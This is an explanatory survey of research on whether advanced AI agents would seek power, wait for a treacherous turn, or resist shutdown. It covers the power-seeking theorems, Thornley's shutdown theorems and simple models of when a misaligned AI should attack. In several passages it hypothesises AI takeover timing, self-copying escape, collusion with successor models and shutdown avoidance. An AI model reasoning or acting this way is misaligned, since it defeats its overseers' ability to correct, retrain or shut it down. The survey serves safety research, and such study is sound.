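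If the agent can extract resources from such a region without any permanent loss, and can use them to achieve more elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is still true if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if the agent could achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 106 with them, and no change to the region could lower its utility by more than 5, it still takes them.

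In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to end up with as many 1s as possible, but values 1s in some regions more than in others. If it places no value on 1s in a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except at most one. If it does value them, it burns bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. Either way, it does not leave the region alone, and people living there would probably dislike the result.

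Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that, contrary to what some expect, plentiful resources in space would not be enough to make a superintelligence ignore humanity, since it could take those and the Earth's as well. It would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with people only while trade gained it more resources than force would.

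The agent in this model is close to omniscient, as the paper acknowledges. It also loses nothing by waiting, because its utility depends only on how things end. The model therefore assumes something like the patience and indifference claims, and derives the seizure of resources from them.

Real agents are seldom optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. The result depends on whether a change of settings, such as a different reward function, would redirect the agent's choices. Suppose that for every setting that leads the agent to a small set of outcomes, n rearrangements of that setting lead it to a larger set, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

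In a version of Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), there are six ways to assign the endings values of 10, 5 and 0. Two of these make death the best ending, and four make a fruit the best. The theorem also covers an agent that picks an ending at random, but not one that chooses death whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure from dangerous rooms. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it would not leave the first room whatever the rewards for the treasure, so changing those rewards cannot redirect it. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the most valuable items are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally easier to redirect, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

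Training also affects which goals an agent ends up with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every reward function compatible with training, meaning that the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

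Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down but cannot return to any state it saw in training. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and another new state does not change how well a goal fits the training. The proof counts the states that the agent could keep returning to and whose expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is more than one. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

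More states count when the agent is more patient. A state that the agent can reach in two steps and then occupy forever counts if γ is above 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.82 if the state takes ten steps to reach, and to about 0.97 if it takes 100.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and is equally likely to learn any compatible one. It also assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect that reward at every later step. The last two assumptions favour staying on. An agent that expected a penalty at every step would have a reason to shut down.

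### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues and expects many of his points to apply to later theorems that build on them.

He calls one objection premise shifting. The theorems concern shutdown, but they do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which agents go so far as to disempower humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would also have a reason to keep running. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they give little argument for it. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have a reason not to disempower people, since having fewer people to interact with could leave it with fewer options.

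The best reply is to combine the theorems with other results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue directly that an indifferent agent would take resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests an account of when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If every friend in a group would accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. The first argument adds the premise that the agent cares little about people, and the second adds the premise that it is in conflict with them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

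Thorstad also argues that if the theorems do describe a danger, developers could easily remove it. They could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent could move freely between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the worked example, a very patient agent has a 75% probability of avoiding shutdown. If a Dreamland of 97 states replaced shutdown, the agent's probability of avoiding it would be 3%, because only three of the 100 permanent states would lie outside it.

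If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could solve the problem by telling them about it. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the response that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them about equally. But in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, which undermines the conclusion about shutdown because it was reached by counting states.

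A defender of the theorems could instead count the features an agent might care about. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this for Montezuma's Revenge by attaching rewards to keys, swords, torches and amulets. A thousand rooms with the same contents would then count as one outcome. If all 97 states of Dreamland had the same reward, the probability of staying out would return to 75%. However, the defender would have to explain which features an AI could come to care about, and that depends on its training as well as its environment.

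The most serious objection is what Thorstad calls motivational inertness. An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a reassigned version of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut down, even if most reassignments of those numbers favour staying on. The reassignments matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had those values. If he also considers blackmailing or murdering her, many more reassignments favour crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks an AI with good though imperfect training could likewise reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

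Krakovna and Kramar, who wrote before him, provide the best reply. Training shows how an agent behaves in training situations. Many goals could fit that behaviour and still lead to different choices in a new situation, so at least some of the reassignments are real possibilities.

This reply depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies will usually not rob a young man in an unfamiliar town either, although robbing him and leaving him alone are both compatible with how they behaved at home. The CoinRun agent shows that simple systems can generalise badly, but Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. The theorems cannot settle this, because they do not model how an agent learns its values.

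### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would have random desires, and works out what it would probably do. Sia's desires are modelled as a random number for each "world", a complete way things could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. A world includes what Sia does, so Sia could dislike seizing power even if it liked the results.

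In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with only one possible outcome is worth the value Sia's desires give that outcome, which may be very high or very low. An option with many possible outcomes is worth an average of their values, which will usually be close to the middle. The best and worst options are therefore both more likely to be ones with predictable results. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires. The spread of an option's possible values is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a guaranteed outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely outcomes. The resulting bias can be modest. In one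 illustration with three options, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will certainly make it choose a. Keeping them lets Sia choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads only to a third. If the values Sia assigns to the three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3.

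The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being the best, so Sia will probably wait. The same reasoning gives a 3/4 chance of avoiding shutdown in the worked example, because shutdown is one of four possible endings.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. To show that the option leading to more choices can also be the more dangerous one, he imagines Sia, an agent with random desires. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Improving its own mind could also make the future less predictable, which would count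 against self-improvement.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Some people suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence little. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so an assumption about costs is also an assumption about the agent's desires. A defender of convergence could answer that real decisions seldom resemble Russian roulette, and that survival and resources usually lead to more choices. Gallow accepts that survival or resources may go together with more choices in particular decisions. But he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities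 to the decisions a superintelligence might face, so he cannot use his model to determine how often this would happen.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the convergence claim while assuming as little as possible about the agent's goals. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. Its utility function is random, with every reassignment of utilities among the outcomes equally likely. No utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent does not value all outcomes equally. Delay does not lower the agent's utility unless the outcomes differ in when things happen.

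Each position in the tree gives an agent a range of lotteries to choose from. A lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney considers four meanings of "wider" and proves what each implies for an agent's choice between two positions, X and Y.

| Why X offers more power than Y | What an agent with random goals does |
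|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie inside X's range, away from its edges | Is almost certain to choose X |
| X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others besides | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies inside X's range, away from its edges | Is more likely to choose X |

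Extra money or computing power could move an agent from Y to X in the second row, if it improved the agent's chances of success whatever its goal. An agent that could make this move would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney agrees that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they support more specific claims, including the one about survival. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which should lead to much the same probabilities of outcomes as its destruction would. Survival therefore adds to its options without removing any.

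This argument for survival fails in Gallow's model, where surviving and doing nothing is a different world from being destroyed, and Sia might prefer either for its own sake. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent cares only about results or also about how they come about. Tarsney accepts that an agent could be averse to seeking power. But he suggests that someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals should think an attraction to power is just as likely, so the agent might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

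He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both agents' choices.

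Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim is partly true but may have little predictive value, because real options usually involve trade-offs of this kind. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems would be anything like random, and he allows that they may be aligned well enough with human values to make any power the systems gain harmless.

The claim is more informative about an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any utility function, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Most agents would therefore find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He expects the claim to be much less informative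 if AI agents are in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything near absolute power and those who pursue power run great risks and give up the chance of a quiet life.

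## Whether waiting costs a long-horizon agent anything

An AI that would probably fail if it tried to take over the world today might have a better chance in a few years. It should wait if the improvement outweighs what it would lose in the meantime. Supporters of the patience claim think an agent that cares about the distant future would lose almost nothing by waiting, so it could hold back until success was close to certain. Critics reply that an AI may not have long before its developers retrain it, replace it or find out what it is planning.

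### The case for patience

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a weak AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, then attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its final goals may have been the same throughout. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, attributes the switch to changes in what the AI can do. While it is weak, the AI gets more from trade and cooperation than it could take by force, and it has reason to seem friendly because its operators could still shut it down or alter its goals. Once it is strong, it can take what it wants and resist its operators.

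If Bostrom is right, people might see each new, smarter AI behave better than the last and conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. The pattern would reverse once an AI became strong enough to overpower humans.

A treacherous turn could come soon, since an AI that improved very quickly might go from weak to unstoppable in weeks. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the wait could be much longer. Software does not age, so decades might mean little to an AI with long-term goals. It could spend them earning trust and working its way into power grids, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains. People would willingly hand over control because the systems were convenient and efficient. By the time the AI acted openly, they would depend on it too heavily to put up much resistance. Yampolskiy accepts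 that a sudden takeover is also plausible, but thinks that writers on AI risk have neglected the slow kind.

People's growing dependence on AI is a reason to expect an AI's chances to improve if it waits. An AI doesn't age, which removes one disadvantage of waiting, but others remain. Its developer can replace it while it still works perfectly. People may also come to depend on AI in general without depending on the model that is waiting. For example, a hospital that couldn't function without AI might still switch to a better model every year.

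### A simple model of when to act

The following model shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, and its success rates and risks are not estimates for any real system. Let p₀ be an AI's chance of success if it attempts a takeover now, and pₜ its chance if it waits t years. Three rates reduce the value of waiting:

- r is the agent's time preference, the yearly rate at which it discounts a result simply for coming later. It is another way of expressing the discount factor, since γ = exp(−r) when each step is a year. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to an r of about 0.01.
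- g is the share of the resources within the agent's reach that disappears each year.
- h is the hazard rate, the yearly risk that the agent loses its chance to act.

If success today has a value of 1, acting now is worth p₀ and waiting is worth pₜ × exp(−(r + g + h)t). Waiting is therefore better when

pₜ/p₀ > exp((r + g + h)t).

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance now and would have a 99% chance in ten years, and that r and g are close to zero. With a 5% risk each year of losing its chance, it has about a 60% probability of still being able to act after ten years (0.95¹⁰). Waiting is then worth 0.59, which beats the 0.5 from acting now. With a 20% yearly risk, waiting is worth only 0.11. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 6.6%. (The formula treats the risk as continuous, so a 5% yearly risk corresponds to an h of about 0.051, and 20% to about 0.223.)

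A real agent would have more than two dates to choose from. If the percentage growth rate of its chance of success is falling, it should wait until that rate drops to r + g + h. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports a similar rule from Binder (2021), under which people should launch a superintelligence when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

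Now suppose that the AI's chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every year. The rule gives these results:

| Yearly loss from waiting | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | After about 1 year | 76% |
| 5% | After about 3 years | 93% |
| 1% | After about 5 years | 98.6% |
| One part in 5 billion | After about 31 years | Nearly 100% |

Only an agent that loses very little each year by waiting will wait until it can safely count on success. At a yearly loss of 20%, the best plan has nearly a one in four chance of failing. Even the agent in the last row eventually acts, because after three decades further delay gains it almost nothing.

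### How fast resources move out of reach

The figure of one part in 5 billion comes from cosmology. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which light sent from Earth could never reach them. The region still within reach is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and around three of them become unreachable every year.

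Three galaxies are a tiny proportion of the total, though an enormous loss by human standards. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so g is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. It would take 50 million years to lose 1%, and a billion years to lose about 20%. Ord found that these proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. He concluded that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of surviving to the launch by one part in 5 billion. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will continue to accelerate, as the most widely accepted cosmological model predicts.

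Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even if everyone has an ordinary biological body. Even so, a small change in the chance that colonisation happens at all matters much more than a change in its date, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the date only by years or decades. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

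Ord and Bostrom were writing about human civilisation, not an AI planning a takeover. Their reasoning carries over by analogy to an agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity and does not care when it gets them. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would lose about one part in 500 million of its potential paperclips by waiting ten years. An agent that wanted only what it could make on Earth would lose even less to the expansion of space. So g is negligible for delays of years or decades, and the patience claim depends almost entirely on r and h.

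### Retraining and replacement

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that is still in training and has a goal that means nothing to people. The AI understands its situation and behaves well to earn high scores, but training could still replace its goal with another meaningless one. Although people would see little difference between the two goals, the AI could lose nearly everything it originally wanted.

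Some researchers think an AI that behaves well during training would protect its goal from change. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so if an AI already behaves that way, there may be no pressure on its goal to change. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the strong form of this idea the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it. He credits Katja Grace with observing that an AI behaving well so it can make paperclips later would act just like one behaving well so it can make staples later. Training that rewards only behaviour would not favour either goal, so the AI's goal could drift from one to the other.

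An AI's goals may also be hard to separate from its skills and habits. Carlsmith imagines a trillionaire who offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. The altruist intends to give the money away, but might end up loving well-stacked bricks and caring little about charity.

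An agent might tolerate smaller changes to its goal. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into a maximiser of blue paperclips, some resources would go on paint, but the original agent would still get most of what it wanted. Such drift works like another discount rate in the waiting model. If each year of training removes 5% of the value that the AI's present goal assigns to a later success, waiting reduces expected value as much as a 5% yearly risk of losing the chance altogether. The forum post similarly suggests that an AI would weigh its rate of "goal decay" against the improvement in its chances. It adds that an AI halfway through a large change might consider the remaining half small and not act to prevent it, even though the original AI would have rejected the whole change.

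An AI can lose its chance for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour. A competitor's model may overtake it, or the board may fire the chief executive and cancel the project. The post's guess is that this risk is lower than the risk from training. But this risk is much harder for the AI to avoid, so it may limit how long the AI can wait to raise its probability of success by the last few percentage points.

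Replacement matters less to an agent whose successors will pursue the same goal. Carlsmith describes a company that trains a new model every year. This year's model can't escape human control, but the one due in two years could. Protecting its goal through its own training does not help this year's model much, because it will never get the chance to escape. To pass its goal on, it would have to shape the goals of the next model, which would then have to do the same for the one after, with people monitoring both. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether a model would know how to do this or get enough opportunities.

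He worries more that models from one company, which have similar designs and training data, might end up with similar goals without any effort by the earlier model. Even if their goals differed somewhat, they might be much closer to each other's than to a person's. This year's model could then hide weaknesses in the company's security for its successor to exploit, expecting to like the result. The relevant hazard rate would be the risk that no model with similar goals ever succeeds, which could be far lower than the risk that any one model is replaced.

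Models with different goals might instead make a deal in which the earlier one helps the later one escape in return for a share of what it gains. But the later model may not exist yet when the earlier one must decide, and once free it could break the agreement. Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently advanced AIs could predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate anyway. Carlsmith thinks this assumes too much about systems only somewhat more capable than people.

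### Rivals and discovery

Rival AIs give an agent a reason to act sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want no competitors, but point out that it would not control how soon one might appear. This could force a young AI to act before it was ready. Carlsmith describes an AI at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, a very large number of AIs with different goals may be competing for power, and this one might get a small share or nothing. In the waiting model, the AI's chance of taking part could rise while the value of success fell.

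Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prefer faster plans, all else equal, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. They have met several people who worry that AI will persuade humanity to stop having children and die out over the next hundred years, but they see no reason why an AI would choose such a slow plan when it could act faster.

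This seems to contradict Yampolskiy's picture of an AI that waits for decades, mostly because the two sides make different assumptions about the alternatives to waiting. Yampolskiy's AI waits because a slow plan is more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that could quickly build its own factories and supply chains, and so would need human trust much less. They too expect it to hide its activities until people can no longer stop it. If it could reach that point within months, decades of further waiting would add risk and gain it very little.

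An AI could also make waiting safer by escaping first. Copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control would end the threat of retraining, and a hidden copy would survive the deletion of the original. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might keep a copy running in a solar-powered trailer in the desert. An AI might therefore hurry to escape but then wait to take over. However, an escape attempt could fail or alert people to the danger. An escaped copy would also stop receiving its developer's improvements, and newer models could overtake it.

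If waiting is risky, the first takeover attempt may come from a fairly weak system. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises the possibility that this system would be far better than people at some tasks but still worse than them at many others. People would have a better chance of stopping it than of stopping a superintelligence that had chosen when to act. Defeating it would not prevent a later, better attempt, but it would show people what to expect.

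Commenters on the post disagreed about whether such a system would time its takeover attempt well. One expected some early systems to act too soon and others to wait too long, because nothing had made them good at this kind of decision. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave fairly rationally. The first commenter replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason poorly about its own future selves. A third held a view close to Barnett's, that an AI without overwhelming power would consider trade, legal rights or open advocacy before a takeover.

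### How far ahead an agent's goals reach

Even with a low hazard rate, an agent has no reason to wait for a takeover that would come too late to serve its goals. Carlsmith notes that writers sometimes assume "temporally impartial" goals, which give no weight to when something happens. An agent with these goals would give up a great deal to control distant galaxies, even if reaching them took millions of years. Carlsmith allows that impartial goals may be simpler than goals with a particular time limit, but he considers this weak evidence that training will produce them.

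Training cannot reward an AI for results that come after training ends. A company that trains a model on month-long tasks can penalise it for ignoring consequences within that month, but not for failing to care about galaxies in the year five trillion. If the model ever sacrificed its current task for those galaxies, training would discourage that behaviour.

Even so, developers have reasons to want AIs that look well beyond the current task. They might reward a model now for decisions they expect to raise profits in three years. Safety training can have a similar effect, since developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. Carlsmith expects such pressures to make long-term goals more likely. He also worries that developers would struggle to tell exactly which long-term goal they had instilled, since they could not wait to see the results.

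A planning horizon of a few years would be long enough to make waiting worthwhile if the opportunity to act came soon. An AI that discounts the future at 5% a year loses over 60% of the value of success by waiting 20 years, but less than 3% by waiting six months. A treacherous turn may therefore require little patience if AI is progressing quickly, because the system, or a successor with similar goals, may soon be strong enough to act. However, faster progress may also mean that the system is replaced sooner.

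An AI that waits during training also has to do what its developers reward instead of pursuing its own goal. Whether this matters depends on what it could achieve in the meantime. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model could make about a dozen paperclips before its developers caught and modified it, or 10⁷⁰ if it waited and eventually took over. A model that valued every paperclip equally would wait even if its chance of ever succeeding were tiny, but one that mainly wanted there to be at least one paperclip would probably make some now. An AI gives up little by cooperating while it waits if the rewarded behaviour happens to suit it anyway, for example because it enjoys its assigned work.

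### Agents that change their minds about waiting

The simple model assumes that an agent will stick to its plan. It will if it discounts future results by the same factor for every step of delay, because the relative value of two results then stays the same as they get closer. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that rationality does not require this form of discounting. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937 because it made the mathematics manageable, and he stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Almost any other form leads to time-inconsistent preferences, which means the agent's future self will disagree with some of the plans it makes today.

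Their example uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward due in t days is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. On Monday, an agent compares getting 16 units on Tuesday with getting 30 on Wednesday. The 16 units are worth half their full value, or 8, and the 30 are worth a third, or 10, so it plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 16 units are available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 are still a day away and worth 15, so it takes the 16.

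An AI could abandon a patient plan for a takeover in the same way. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically by the year, and would have a 48% chance of success next year or a 90% chance the year after. This year, the later attempt looks better, at 0.30 against 0.24. But when next year comes, attacking immediately is worth 0.48 and waiting another year is worth 0.45, so the AI attacks with a 48% chance of success instead of the 90% it had planned for.

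Time-inconsistent preferences could also lead to endless delay. People with such preferences often put off unpleasant jobs because they always expect to do them tomorrow. An AI that disliked the immediate drawbacks of a takeover might keep postponing it for the same reason.

A sophisticated agent would foresee this and try to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could rewrite its preferences so that its future self discounts from the date of the change. If m is the number of periods since then, a reward due in t more periods gets a weight of 1/(1 + t + m). In their example, an agent that made this change on Monday would on Tuesday still value the two rewards at 8 and 10, and would wait as planned. The agent could instead restrict its future self's choices. It might even make that self less intelligent or give it worse information, so that following the old plan seemed safer than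 making a new one.

An AI's developers might have prevented it from rewriting itself. The AI might also delay the change to avoid revealing that it could alter its own goals, which would be a small part of a treacherous turn. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AI undergoing very rapid self-improvement might not want to take even a few nanoseconds to make the change, because resources would be slipping out of reach as the universe expanded. This reason is very weak because, on Ord's figures, a nanosecond's delay puts only about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ of the reachable universe out of reach, so almost any benefit from a more reliable plan would justify the delay.

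They think an AI whose preferences emerge unpredictably will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This argument relies on counting possible discounting rules, much as the power-seeking theorems rely on counting reward functions. Thorstad's objection to those theorems, that training does not pick among the possibilities at random, applies here too. An agent that did not discount at all would also be time-consistent. Still, a long horizon is not enough to make an agent patient in practice, because the agent must also be able to make its future selves follow the plan.

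### When people die during the delay

An agent that cares about people alive today has much more to lose by waiting. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which concerns when humanity should launch superintelligence, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. He assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, raising average remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy when

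(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom compares deciding when to launch to deciding when to have risky heart surgery. A patient can postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but may die while waiting. When Bostrom allows for safety research that gradually reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough, and with very slow progress waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most once they can study the real system.

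The waiting model can also include the people who die during the wait. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year, more than a hundred million times the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. Consider an AI that could end most deaths if it succeeded, and cared only about saving people alive now. If its chance of failure started at 50% and halved every year, it would do best to act after about four years. With the same odds, an indifferent agent that lost nothing by waiting except the galaxies that move out of reach would wait about 31 years.

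In Bostrom's models, a discount rate of 3% a year makes the best launch date later when life after the launch is no better than life before it, only longer. This is because the extra centuries count for less, while the risk of dying immediately counts almost in full. If life after the launch is much better, discounting can favour an earlier date. The simple model does not include the delaying effect because its agent gets nothing while it waits and so has nothing to lose. An AI that was doing fairly well under human control might be impatient and still refuse to gamble on a takeover.

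An agent that cares about welfare does not always lose much by waiting, either. The 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who already exist. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that, for utilitarians who count all possible future lives, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He thought that anyone concerned mainly with existing people should put more weight on speed, since those people might otherwise die before they could benefit. An AI that cared equally about everyone who might ever live could therefore be almost as patient as a paperclip maximiser, so its willingness to wait would be weak evidence that it was indifferent to people.

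## How patience affects an agent's willingness to be shut down

The more an agent values results that lie in the future, the more it loses if people switch it off today. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, turned this observation into a theorem. The problem in his title, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design a powerful agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button
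- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Some competent systems already meet these requirements. MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind, has no information about the shutdown button and could not stop people from pressing it. The problem arises for agents that have this information and can interfere with the button, for example by copying themselves to another server or talking people out of pressing it.

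### Three theorems

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or try to make it more or less likely to be pressed. He proves that the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause it if it prefers to stop. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently, favors higher chances of the outcomes it prefers, and does not mind interfering with the button as such. The theorem also assumes that interfering uses no resources.

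This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about whether it keeps running, but Thornley's next theorem shows that a useful agent will often have such a preference if its preferences are complete. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must therefore prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30, it has a reason to hasten or delay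 shutdown.

Interfering with a shutdown button takes time, energy and computing power. This might discourage an agent, but Thornley's theorem about patience shows why developers can't rely on it. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). These preferences must also depend only on how well the agent does at each step and when it shuts down, and not on what other options are available. If such an agent is ever willing to do worse at one step to do better later, then in some cases it will also accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up to do so.

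Thornley illustrates this with the fact-finding agent. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts in its second step than 50 in its first. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or runs for another step and finds nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing now and 101 facts in the next step to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to keep running. This takes very little patience. If the agent discounts each step by a constant factor γ, any γ above about 0.495 is enough.

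Turner and colleagues' shutdown result also concerns very patient agents. They counted how many reward functions favour staying on, whereas Thornley asks how much a particular agent would give up to stay on.

### What staying on is worth

Consider an agent that gains 1 unit in every step while it is running and nothing after shutdown. People are certain to switch it off at the next step unless it interferes, which would reduce the chance to 50%. If it survives, it will run forever. The steps it would gain are worth

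γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

so the agent would pay up to 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ) for an even chance of getting them.

| γ | Most the agent would pay | Present value of a result due in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 units | 0.1% of its full value |
| 0.67 | 1 unit | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 units | 35% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 units | 90% |

An agent with a γ above two thirds would sacrifice everything it produces in the current step to avoid being shut down. At γ = 0.99, it would give up 11 times as much as at γ = 0.9. If the agent lost 1 unit for each step it ran instead of gaining 1, it would give up the same amounts to make sure people switched it off.

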